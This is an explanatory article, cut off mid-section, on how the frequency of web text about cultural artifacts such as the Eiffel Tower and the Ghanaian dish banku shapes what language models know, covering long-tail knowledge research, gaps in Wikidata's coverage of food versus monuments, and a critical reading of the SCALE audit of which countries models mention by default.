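# How web popularity skews what language models know about local culture

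## How web frequency becomes model knowledge: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It gets its facts from the text its developers train it on, most of which comes from the web. The web covers human culture unevenly. Famous buildings and battles have thousands of pages in many languages, while a dish that a whole region eats every week may have only a few. This affects what models can tell people about cultural artifacts, which are named things tied to a community's way of life, such as dishes, garments, festivals and buildings.

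Two cultural artifacts help explain how web frequency becomes model knowledge. The Eiffel Tower is a 330-metre iron tower in Paris, finished in 1889, and nearly six million people visited it in 2022. Banku is a staple food in Ghana. Cooks ferment a dough of maize and cassava, boil and knead it until it is smooth, and serve it in balls with soup, okra stew, or pepper sauce and fish. Banku matters much more than the tower in daily life in Accra, but the tower appears more often on the web.

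### From the world to an answer

Before a model can learn a fact from text, someone has to write it down. Tourists, historians and heritage bodies write about the Eiffel Tower unprompted, but people who make banku mostly learned by watching someone else, and few have a reason to publish the method. Some of what people write goes into a knowledge base, a machine-readable database of entities and the relations between them. The largest open one is Wikidata. Far more stays on ordinary web pages, which crawlers (programs that follow links and copy what they find) gather in bulk. Developers then filter the copied pages to make a pretraining corpus.

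During pretraining, the model works through that corpus, predicting each next word or word fragment. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. One page about banku produces one small adjustment. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe the average adjustment towards a fact *f* as proportional to *p(f)*, the fact's share of the training text. Rare facts get weak and irregular adjustments, which later text can overwrite.

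Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of repetition experimentally. They inserted passages, biographies and other texts into a web corpus, each a randomly chosen number of times from 0 to 256, and trained models on the result. The models remembered texts better when there were more copies. The same copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) than in one of 100 billion, because they made up a smaller share of it. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer remembered them. A model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorize a text than one with 1 billion. A bigger crawl therefore does not by itself help a model learn about banku. If the new pages are mostly about other things, the existing pages on banku have less effect.

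Varied wording also helps a model learn a fact. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li added paraphrases of invented biographies to the training text, and recall of the facts in them rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. The Eiffel Tower benefits from both frequent mentions and varied wording, since thousands of authors have described it in their own words.

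A few facts in a corpus occur very often, but most occur rarely. Researchers call these rare facts the long tail. Facts about banku are partway along the tail but far from its end, because banku has its own encyclopedia article, which many local dishes lack.

After pretraining, developers use sample instructions, human ratings and reasoning tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant. This stage, called post-training, probably adds little knowledge about banku, but it can change whether the model mentions the dish, because raters may reward safe, general answers over specific ones. The last factor is the prompt. "What is banku?" names the dish, while "What should I cook tonight?" is an underspecified prompt, meaning that it names no country or culture, so the answer shows what the model mentions by default.

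### Popularity and how researchers measure it

Web popularity is how often people write about a thing, search for it or link to it. It depends on who has internet access, spare time and a reason to post, and much less on what people do every day. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) draws on culturally significant Wikidata entities that have images, and lists 332,650 for Germany but 29,574 for India, which has more than fifteen times the population. Coverage also varies by topic. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that food and clothing are less documented than other topics, and note that both vary by region and change quickly.

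Nobody can measure popularity across the whole web, so researchers use different proxies. The most direct is the document count, the number of training documents that mention an entity. It requires access to the training corpus, which many companies keep private. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead used monthly Wikipedia page views as an easily obtained estimate of how much people discuss an entity online. Others count the hyperlinks that point to an entity's Wikipedia page. Stepanyan and colleagues ranked artifacts by their popularity in web search.

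These measures can disagree. Page views record what readers look up, and few people in Accra need to look up banku. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia after labelling the entities in every passage, then compared several measures with the models' accuracy on factual questions. The number of passages mentioning both the subject of a question and its answer tracked accuracy better than page views did. Document counts, however, depend on the name searched for. Fante speakers call a drier version of banku *ɛtsew*, and Ewe speakers eat the closely related *akple*, so a search for "banku" would miss pages that use only those words.

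### The evidence that document counts matter

The best-known demonstration is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and estimated how many training documents a model could have learned each answer from. They used entity linking, in which software finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a knowledge base. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted every document that mentions both Dante Alighieri and Florence as relevant, because a text that names both the subject and the answer often states the fact that connects them. They ran the linker over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora.

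The count of relevant documents is rough. When the researchers read one "relevant" document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. They also dropped every question with no relevant documents, reasoning that the linker had probably failed. The study therefore covers facts that are rare in the training text but not facts that are missing from it.

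Even so, accuracy rises strongly with the number of relevant documents. The largest model in BLOOM, an open model family with a public training corpus, has 176 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents and above 55% on those with about ten thousand. The same trend appeared in GPT-Neo, another model family, and on Natural Questions, another question set. Counts of documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy less well. They did not correlate with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times.

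Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by giving human annotators the questions along with the background text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. When GPT-Neo models received the right Wikipedia paragraph with each question, their results followed much the same pattern as the annotators'.

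This is still only a correlation, so the team tested for causation. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web crawl. Then they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents for those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall, which may explain some of the drop. The random insertions in *Hubble* do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

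A different crawl probably wouldn't do much to fix the shortage. The five corpora came from different sources, one of them from pages that Reddit users had linked to, yet ranking the questions by how much support they had gave similar results in each corpus (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### What researchers have learned since

Badhe and colleagues accept that long-tail knowledge is linked to frequency but treat rarity as only part of its definition. They sort the long tail by language, culture, specialist field and time, and trace how knowledge is lost at every stage of building and using a model. Before training starts, the software that splits text into fragments tends to keep common English words whole and break up rare names, which makes the names harder to learn. Post-training can teach a model to hedge or decline when a topic is obscure. When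 the model answers, common sampling methods discard unlikely words, which may include the correct rare name. The survey gathers these possible causes from many separate studies and does not estimate how much each contributes.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. The first test gave the model the article's own text up to the point where the answer appears, to check whether it had stored the fact at all. The second asked plain questions without that text. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% from the least-viewed. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

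This makes an older forecast outdated. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that a BLOOM-style model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but frontier models have evidently stored far more rare facts than that forecast suggested. Small models still fail to store many facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a study of models that continue their pretraining on new documents, finds that frequency is the strongest predictor of what the models retain, and that they never learned some rare entities.

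All of these figures concern facts that someone has written up, mostly on Wikipedia. A large recent model very likely has some record of banku, but it may have none of a dish with no article.

### Four kinds of gap

When a model fails to mention a cultural artifact, the cause may lie at any step between the artifact itself and the model's answer, and each cause needs a different remedy. The examples below are invented.

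A **documentation gap** means that an artifact is missing from the text or database a model could learn from. Suppose a fishing village makes a smoked-crab porridge for naming ceremonies, and nobody has posted about it. Evidence for this gap has to come from outside the model. Villagers would need to confirm that the dish exists, and a corpus search for all its names and spellings would need to find nothing.

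A **learning gap** occurs when the artifact is in the training data but appears too rarely for the model to learn it. Suppose a search of the corpus finds six pages describing a striped belt that weavers make in one Andean valley, but the model cannot describe the belt. A single failed question is weak evidence of a learning gap because, as Calderon and colleagues showed, the model may have stored a fact that it fails to recall. The evidence is much stronger if the model also fails when given the opening of one of those pages or a list of possible answers.

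A **default gap** exists when a model can supply an artifact if asked directly but does not mention it otherwise. For example, a model might explain a Ghanaian harvest festival accurately on request, yet answer "Tell me about some festivals" with Christmas, Diwali and Carnival every time. Any short list leaves out nearly every festival, so one omission does not establish a default gap. The evidence for one is that the model answers direct questions about the artifact correctly but omits it across many runs of many underspecified prompts.

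A **language gap** occurs when a model shows knowledge in one language but not in another. It might describe a wedding cloth correctly in English but call it a kind of drum when asked the same question in Twi. Testing for this requires a careful translation and a control, such as a question about the Eiffel Tower. If the model also gets the control wrong in Twi, the problem is with its Twi in general.

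Several of these gaps can affect the same artifact, and testing with one question in one language isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Country, language and culture

Most studies sort artifacts by country or language because those labels are easy to get. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) looked at 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and concluded that the field's datasets rely more on such coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science.

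Neither label fits well. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark that groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one heading. Language has a similar problem. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Both labels also fit banku poorly. The word belongs to the Ga-Dangme, one of several peoples in southern Ghana, while the Ewe, who prefer akple, live on both sides of the border with Togo. Many Ghanaians would ask about either dish in English. A model could score well for "Ghana" by knowing about banku alone, without knowing anything about what people cook in the north of the country.

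## Wikidata: why monuments are catalogued and dishes are not

Wikidata is a free database that anyone can edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, launched it in 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Volunteers write some entries by hand, but bots (programs that edit automatically) copy in a large share from other databases. Bulk copying favours things that are already on a list. Many governments have listed historic buildings for generations, but few have tried to list dishes.

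Wikidata reaches language models in several ways. Wikipedia draws some of its content from it, although the Wikimedia researcher Isaac Johnson found in 2020 that this affected the content of only about 5% of English articles. Since October 2025, a search tool, the Wikidata Embedding Project, has made it easier for AI systems to look up entries directly. Researchers also use Wikidata to build collections of cultural artifacts for testing models, as Stepanyan and colleagues did, so a dish with no entry may be missing from the tests too. A missing entry alone does not prove a documentation gap, because a model may have learned about the dish from ordinary web pages.

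### How an entry works

Most entries are items. An item can represent any topic, concept or object, from the 1988 Summer Olympics to love, according to Wikidata's *Help:Items*. It has a label (the thing's most common name), a short description, and aliases for other names. Editors fill in these fields separately for each language. The item also holds statements, each pairing a property with one or more values. On Marie Curie's item, the property "occupation" has the values "physicist" and "chemist". Editors can attach a reference to a statement to show its source.

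The property "instance of" records what kind of thing an item is. Earth, for example, is an instance of planet. The property "subclass of" links one kind of thing to a broader kind, such as human to mammal. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata* (2024) notes that Wikidata keeps its system of classes among the rest of its data rather than separately. Volunteers build the system as they go along, and *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reports that its coverage and format are inconsistent as a result.

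A protected town house in Leipzig fits this structure easily. It is an instance of a building, with one address and one pair of coordinates. Wikidata already has a value for official monument status in Saxony, the German state where Leipzig is located, and editors enter it under the property "heritage designation" (WikiDP, *heritage monument in Saxony*). The house's number in the state register distinguishes it from every other house in the street.

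Banku is harder to enter because it is a kind of food, not a single object. An editor could make it an instance of "type of food or dish" or a subclass of a broader food, and the choice affects who can find it. Stepanyan and colleagues collected food and clothing from Wikidata by following "instance of" and "part of" links, a method that would miss a dish recorded only as a subclass.

The editor must also decide whether the Fante *ɛtsew* and the Ewe *akple* are aliases of banku or separate dishes with their own items. "Ghana" is the obvious value for the dish's origin, but many Ewe live in Togo. Wikidata allows several values for one property, so the editor can record a shared or disputed origin, but each value should have a source.

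These differences make it hard to count artifacts by type, and there seems to be no reliable published count of Wikidata's monuments, dishes, garments and festivals. Any total would depend on which classes the researcher included. Stepanyan and colleagues searched nearly forty classes for landmarks, from palaces to nightclubs, but only four for cuisine and five for clothing. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of everything they collected, though the choice of classes may explain part of that share.

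### How monuments entered in bulk

In 2010, Wikipedia volunteers in the Netherlands started a photography contest called Wiki Loves Monuments. Participants photographed protected buildings and uploaded the pictures to Wikimedia Commons, a free library of images and other media. The first contest produced about 12,500 photographs. In 2013, more than 50 countries took part, and participants uploaded about 370,000 pictures.

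The contest relied on lists of what counted as a monument. Volunteers listed each country's monuments in tables on Wikipedia, and software combined the tables into a single database. According to Wikimedia Commons' *Commons:Monuments database*, the database contains over 1.6 million listings from more than 50 countries, in over 25 languages. The page is now marked as mostly of historic interest, with instructions to add new monuments to Wikidata.

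Wikimedia Sweden, an association that supports Wikipedia and its sister projects, set out to move the listings into Wikidata. infoDOCKET's *Wikimedia Sweden Announces Important Cultural Heritage Information Project* (2016) describes an 18-month project with UNESCO, supported by a US$300,000 grant from a Swedish lottery's culture foundation. The project covered "immovable heritage", such as monuments and archaeological sites, which excluded dishes and garments.

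In *Wiki Loves…. Wikidata!* (2022), Axel Petterson of Wikimedia Sweden explained how such an import works. The organisers first check that the list is up to date and that its licence allows reuse. They then put it into a spreadsheet or similar format and name its source, so that every new item can have a reference. Next they match the list against existing items to avoid duplicates. Each monument needs only a name, a type, a location and a unique identifier, preferably from the authority that protects it. If the data is clean, the process may take only a few hours.

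Petterson suggests using this method for nature reserves as well as buildings, and a list of Ghanaian dishes could be added to Wikidata in much the same way. But someone would first have to compile the list, decide which names refer to the same dish and release the result under a suitable licence. For buildings, heritage offices have often done most of this work already.

Public institutions have helped with more than lists. In 2013, the Swedish National Heritage Board held an event where its staff linked Wikipedia articles to records in its databases. The board also connected 12,495 photographs from the monuments contest to its registers of buildings and archaeological sites. In Switzerland, a project on Opendata.ch, a site for open-data projects, set out to correct and update Wikidata's entries on Swiss monuments using a government inventory. It was part of a wider Wikidata project that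 had changed its name from "Cultural heritage" to "Built heritage".

The transfer of the 1.6 million listings to Wikidata is incomplete, so the figure is not a count of monuments in Wikidata. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, the imports for Serbia, Norway and Danish buildings are listed as finished, but the overall task is still open and unassigned. Phabricator's *Overview and update of the state of Monuments database import to Wikidata* describes a table of progress by country as probably out of date.

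The imports also cover some countries better than others. Where there is no accessible register, there is little to import. Petterson adds that lists in languages outside the Indo-European family, especially those in scripts other than Latin or Cyrillic, need more help from local volunteers. A temple in rural Thailand may therefore be harder to add than a church in Norway, even when both are on an official list.

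### Rules on notability and sources

Wikidata accepts a new item only if it meets at least one of three conditions: it has a page on Wikipedia or another Wikimedia site; it is a clearly identifiable thing that editors can describe using serious, publicly available references; or it fills a structural need, for example because other items have to refer to it.

A dish can meet these rules without a Wikipedia article if a published cookbook describes it. Banku qualifies because it has an article. The invented smoked-crab porridge from the fishing village would probably fail because nobody has written about it. Wikidata's guidance on verifiability rules out most unpublished or unrecorded material as a source, because other editors cannot check it. A cook who has made the porridge for forty years knows more about it than is in any reference book, but an editor generally cannot cite what she says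 until someone publishes or records it.

Without the rule, anyone could invent a dish and give it a history. But the rule also carries the existing documentation gap over into the database. A government register supplies an acceptable reference for thousands of buildings at once, so a house that few people outside the neighbourhood have heard of can enter Wikidata more easily than a widely eaten stew.

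### Who edits, and in which languages

Volunteers could write the missing food entries one at a time, but whether they do depends on who they are. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (Redi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 250 sources, describes a model by Shaw and Hargittai of how people become Wikipedia editors. A person must use the internet, hear of Wikipedia, visit it, learn that anyone can edit it and make an edit. Some people drop out at every step, and some groups lose more people than others, so a small difference in awareness can become a large one in editing. The gap can also reinforce itself, because sites with little content about a place attract fewer readers there, and so fewer people there become editors.

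Wikidata editors mostly keep to a few subjects that interest them, and Ripoll and colleagues note that they tend to edit in their own language. Bots do not necessarily correct for this. In a doctoral dissertation, Farda Sarbas (2024) found that Wikidata's content is spread unevenly across subject areas and that bots often import from Wikipedia, so their edits draw on a narrow range of sources.

In *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production*, Ma and Zhang (2023) measured the combined effect for Germany and Vietnam, which have populations of similar size. A July 2023 copy of Wikidata listed 290,750 people with German citizenship and 4,744 with Vietnamese citizenship, a ratio of about 61 to 1. The German entries were also fuller, averaging 23 labels and 21 statements each, against 11 and 13 for the Vietnamese entries.

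Ma and Zhang then looked at up to 500 of the most recent edits to each entry. People had edited the German entries somewhat more often (38 edits on average, against 28), but the difference in bot edits was much larger (36 against 16). This suggests that the people who run bots had imported more data about Germans, or had used sources that covered Germans better.

The size of the editing community probably matters too. On Wikidata, 3,419 editors had declared that they knew German, and only 90 that they knew Vietnamese. German Wikipedia had about nine times as many active users as Vietnamese Wikipedia but only about twice as many articles, so the number of articles alone cannot explain the gap in biographies. Ma and Zhang did not test these explanations against each other, and comparing two countries cannot show how much each factor contributes.

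Contrary to the other results, the Vietnamese entries had slightly more links to Wikipedia and its sister sites than the German ones, 3.0 against 2.5. Perhaps most Vietnamese people in Wikidata were added because they already had a Wikipedia article, while many lesser-known Germans were added from other databases. If so, Wikidata gained obscure people the same way it gained obscure buildings, from countries that already had lists of them.

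### A worldwide count of people

In a larger, worldwide audit, *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) compared data on 6.5 million people, downloaded on 6 August 2026, with world population figures. About 53% of the citizenship statements named a country in Western Europe or North America, regions with 14% of the world's people. Kronk reports that these nationalities are over-represented 5.50 times, while those of the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) appear at 0.27 times their expected rate.

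The first of these ratios needs caution, because dividing 53% by 14% gives about 3.8, not 5.50. The figures also cover only the 38% of people who had a citizenship statement. The skew is large on either calculation, but it is not a simple split between West and non-West, since Japan and Indonesia are both among the five most common nationalities. Even so, Indonesia has 4.07% of the citizenship statements and Norway 3.39%, although Indonesia has about fifty times as many inhabitants.

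Kronk also sorted birthplaces into urban and rural by placing them on a map of settlement. Of the birthplaces the software could classify, 2.48% were rural, compared with 27.4% of the world's population. This could matter a great deal for local culture, since many dishes and garments come from villages. But 64% of the people had no birthplace statement, and another 8% had one the software could not classify. Kronk recommends adding coordinates to the items for small towns and villages, which suggests that some rural birthplaces were not counted because their items lacked coordinates. The map also shows settlement at a single date, so a person's birthplace may count as urban if it was a village when they were born but a city later absorbed it.

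Language coverage is also skewed. Every person in the audit had an English label, 68% had a German one, 18% a Hindi one and 5% a Swahili one. Only 42% had an alias in English, and 8% had one in Mandarin. Ripoll and colleagues report that 11 languages account for half of all Wikidata content and that most languages have almost none.

The shortage of labels may be worse for dishes and garments than for people. Languages that share an alphabet can usually reuse the spelling of a person's name, but labelling a dish or garment takes someone who knows the local word. Stepanyan and colleagues give the example of "kimono", which a translator should not turn into "dress". They found that Wikidata's cultural data was most complete in English for every country they studied, so they collected it in English.

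Studies of biographies are only indirect evidence about dishes and clothes. People enter Wikidata because they held office, played a sport professionally or published something, and organisations keep lists of people who do these things. A country could have few biographies and still have well-documented food. The studies show where editors and bots have been most active, and coverage of food and clothing very likely follows the same pattern to some degree. They cannot show how large the difference is for food, or whether dishes are less well covered than buildings within the same country.

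### Is there a cultural gap in Wikidata?

Studies of culture itself give less clear results than the counts of people. Ripoll and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of gaps in Wikidata and called the evidence for a cultural gap "somewhat ambiguous". In one of those studies, Konieczny and Lewoniewski searched 90 million Wikidata items and 40 million Wikipedia articles for signs of Americanisation. They found some in articles about Western cultures but not in articles about other cultures. Ripoll and colleagues could not tell whether the effect came partly from Wikidata or only from Wikipedia.

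Another study in the review found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western ones. This compares how much editors had recorded about artists and works already in Wikidata, so it does not measure how many were missing. A dish could likewise have an item that gives its name and country but no ingredients, aliases or occasions for eating it. Anyone simply counting items would still class the dish as documented.

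Ripoll and colleagues also distinguish gaps that arise within Wikidata from gaps it inherits. If a country has elected few women to the European Parliament, a short list of them may be accurate. But the gap between Western and non-Western artists did not match their number or notability, so the reviewers attribute it to Wikidata itself. The shortage of dishes probably has both kinds of cause, since Wikidata inherited the lack of food registers and Wikimedia's volunteers and funders chose to spend years on buildings.

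The review's categories cover gender, race, wealth, occupation, citizenship, culture, language and how recent a subject is. None of them compares one type of artifact with another, so the review neither supports nor contradicts the idea that Wikidata records monuments better than food. The best evidence for that idea is the history of the imports and Stepanyan and colleagues' finding that food and clothing had thin coverage.

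### Attempts to document food and folk culture

Wikimedia volunteers have tried to extend the monuments contest to other kinds of heritage. In 2013 a contest in North Macedonia accepted photographs of dishes, outfits, tapestries, crafts and dances. Wiki Loves Folklore, an international contest, has collected pictures of folk culture every year since 2019.

A photograph from these contests may be the first freely available one of a festival or a garment. But the contests usually have no official list to match each picture against, so someone still has to write the Wikidata item, find a source, and decide what the thing is called and where it belongs. UNESCO's Representative List of the Intangible Cultural Heritage of Humanity could supply some of this information, and some countries keep their own inventories. But the UNESCO list has only hundreds of entries, and many describe broad traditions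 rather than individual dishes or garments.

No published study seems to have measured whether these efforts have narrowed the gap in coverage between monuments and food. The closest evidence comes from Stepanyan and colleagues, who found thin coverage of food and clothing in a copy of Wikidata from August 2024, five years after Wiki Loves Folklore began. Without an earlier count made the same way, nobody can tell whether coverage was catching up. Volunteers were also importing monuments during part of this period, so the number of food entries could have grown while their share of Wikidata's cultural entries fell.

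## Google's SCALE repository: which countries models mention by default

In 2025 Stepanyan and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, started with Wikidata to build SCALE (Socio-Cultural Artifacts for Language model Evaluation), a repository of named cultural artifacts from 29 countries in 20 languages. They asked two language models about dishes, festivals, landmarks and so on without naming a country, and counted how often the models mentioned each country's artifacts.

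The repository covers seven concepts: cuisine, clothing and accessories, holidays and festivals, landmarks, historical events, sportspeople, and sports teams. Each entry is a name attached to a country and a concept, such as kimono for clothing in Japan, or lavash, a flatbread, for cuisine in Armenia. An artifact that isn't in the repository can't count towards any country's score, so gaps in the repository limit the audit's accuracy.

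### Collecting the artifacts

The first step took names from Wikidata using an extended version of the method behind CUBE, a benchmark for models that generate images from text. CUBE covers cuisine, landmarks and art in eight countries. Its program, described by Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues in *Beyond Aesthetics* (2024), starts from broad Wikidata classes such as "dish" and checks every item that is an instance or subclass of them. It keeps any item that has a country or a country of origin. If an item has neither, the program searches that item's own instances and subclasses, for up to four rounds.

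The program finds biryani, an instance of "dish", in the first round. Bread is also under "dish" but has no country of origin, since people bake it almost everywhere, so the program searches the kinds of bread and finds filone, an Italian loaf. If an editor forgot to enter a country for a stew, the program would leave it out at this point, even though Wikidata has an entry for it.

For CUBE, this search produced about 500,000 items. Kannen and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to remove items that did not seem to belong and add well-known ones that were missing, which left about 300,000. Stepanyan and colleagues widened the search to 29 countries and seven concepts.

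In the second step, the researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to extend the list. For each pair of country and concept, they gave it the names from Wikidata and asked for 30 more. They did this ten times, each time adding the new names to the list the model had to avoid. This pushed it towards less common artifacts and produced up to 300 candidates per pair.

Language models sometimes invent plausible names, but checking every candidate would have cost too much. The researchers therefore ranked the candidates by web search popularity and sent only the bottom 30% to three people from the country concerned, who judged whether each item was part of their country's culture and fitted the category. One "yes" out of three was enough to keep an item, because people from one region may not know a dish from another.

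The other 70% were added without a human check. Stepanyan and colleagues assumed that invented items would have few search results, but Kannen and colleagues had found that result counts can be misleading. Japan Monkey Park, for example, had 75.9 million results because its name contains the word "monkey". An invented dish with a common word in its name could rank high enough to avoid the human check.

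In the third step, the researchers asked people in nine countries (Brazil, Germany, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) to contribute artifacts. They asked only about cuisine, clothing and festivals, because structured databases had little on these concepts. For each concept, the contributors supplied roughly 200 good items that the first two steps had missed. It is unclear whether this means 200 for each country or 200 across all nine, which would be about 22 per country.

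Local people could name things that were missing from Wikidata and from Gemini's lists, but this does not prove that those things are poorly documented. Stepanyan and colleagues say such material is often absent from training data, but they did not search a pretraining corpus for these items. Some may have web pages that a model was trained on, and Gemini might have listed others if given more than ten rounds.

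### What the 90% figure measures

Gemini could add at most 300 items per concept in each country, and the limit was the same for dishes and monuments. Landmarks and historical events make up 90% of the data, so this imbalance must come mainly from Wikidata. The Wikidata search probably contributed, because it used 39 classes for landmarks and only four for cuisine.

However, the number of classes is a poor guide to how much a search will find. "Building" is so broad that removing nightclubs and castles might barely change the total. "Food" is also broad, although the search would have missed dishes entered only as subclasses. The rule for sportspeople included every person with a sport in their entry, yet the five concepts other than landmarks and events together made up only about 10% of the data. That is surprising because Wikidata has so many athletes, and the paper does not give totals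 by concept that would explain it.

CUBE used the same 39 landmark classes and three for cuisine, but it cannot settle the question because Kannen and colleagues did not break down its 300,000 artifacts by concept. They published counts only for CUBE-1K, the smaller set they used as test prompts. That set has 517 dishes and other foods, 295 landmarks and 193 items of art, which includes clothing. Food makes up half of it because the researchers selected the items, using local search results and manual checks. The counts show that the large collection had enough well-known food to fill half a test set, but they don't show its overall proportions.

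Even a perfect search might find far more landmarks than dishes, because a country can have tens of thousands of protected buildings but perhaps only a few thousand named dishes. To show that food is less well documented, researchers would need to estimate what share of a country's dishes and what share of its buildings Wikidata includes. The items that local contributors added are better evidence of missing food and clothing than the 90% figure, although nobody ran the same exercise for landmarks.

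### What the models mentioned

For the audit, Stepanyan and colleagues wrote five underspecified prompts for each concept. One of the cuisine prompts was "My friend is a chef, what dishes can I recommend to them?" They ran the prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o in August and September 2025 with default settings, which cost under $150 in total. For each country and concept, they reported the fraction of answers that included at least one of the country's artifacts.

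The paper does not state how many answers it scored. Every score is a multiple of 0.04, or 1/25, so each score is probably based on 25 answers, five per prompt. Gemini's score for Ghanaian festivals is 0.44, which would mean 11 of the 25 answers mentioned one. An answer that named Homowo, a harvest festival of the Ga people, would count once for Ghana, no matter how many other festivals it listed. The same answer could also count for India, Brazil and Germany, so the countries' scores do not add up to 1.

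Ghana's other scores from Gemini were 0.16 for clothing and zero for the remaining five concepts. Its average across all seven is 0.09 (0.60 ÷ 7). Neither model mentioned a Ghanaian dish from the repository in any of its 25 answers on cuisine, so banku, if it is on the list, never came up.

The table gives some of the scores from Stepanyan and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and GPT-4o second.

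| Country | Cuisine | Festivals | Clothing | Landmarks | Average of all seven concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0 / 0.20 | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| China | 0.20 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.42 |
| France | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0 / 0.08 | 0 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| Japan | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
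| Ghana | 0 / 0 | 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.14 |
| Indonesia | 0 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Nigeria | 0.04 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0 / 0 | 0.03 / 0.05 |

The United States has by far the highest average in both models. Much of its lead comes from sport, landmarks and historical events. American athletes appeared in 96% of Gemini's answers about sportspeople, and American teams in 88% of its answers about teams. On cuisine, festivals and clothing alone, the United States averages 0.44 and China 0.41 with Gemini, and both average 0.57 with GPT-4o. Nigeria and Indonesia average below 0.10 on these concepts in both models.

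Indonesia has more than 270 million people, but Gemini barely mentioned its food, clothes or festivals. Nearly all of Indonesia's average score comes from historical events, where it scored 0.36. One of the event prompts asked about disasters around the world, so the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the eruption of Krakatoa may account for much of that score.

### How the prompts shaped the scores

Gemini's zero for American clothing, an apparent exception to the country's dominance, probably reflects the prompts. Only one of the five clothing prompts asked about dresses from around the world. The others asked for accessories to suit a minimalist style, typical attire from the 1920s, a name for sustainable clothing, and examples of historical jewellery. A model can answer most of these without naming any country's traditional dress.

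The scores fit this explanation. No country scored above 0.20 for clothing with Gemini, and a country would score 0.20 if it came up every time in answer to one of the five prompts and never in answer to the others. A model asked about dresses from around the world is likely to suggest a sari or a hanbok before a pair of jeans, so the United States could easily score zero.

By contrast, all five festival prompts asked about festivals directly, and several invited a list from around the world. The models therefore had far more opportunities to name a festival than a garment, so the prompts cannot support Stepanyan and colleagues' conclusion that the models represent festivals better than clothing.

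Festival scores may also be too high for some countries. The Wikidata search for festivals used the classes "holiday", "public holiday" and "federal holiday", so many countries' lists probably include Christmas and New Year's Day. If so, an answer that mentioned Christmas could count for Canada, Germany and South Africa at once. Gemini's festival scores were 0.76 for Canada, 0.80 for Germany and 0.76 for South Africa, higher than for Mexico (0.56) and Thailand (0.36), two countries whose festivals are well known abroad.

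### Scores that are hard to believe

France scored zero for landmarks with Gemini and 0.08 with GPT-4o, while Peru scored 0.72 and 1.00 on the same prompts. One of the prompts was "List beautiful landmarks", and the Eiffel Tower is among the most written-about landmarks in the world. Gemini is very unlikely to have left out every French landmark in 25 answers.

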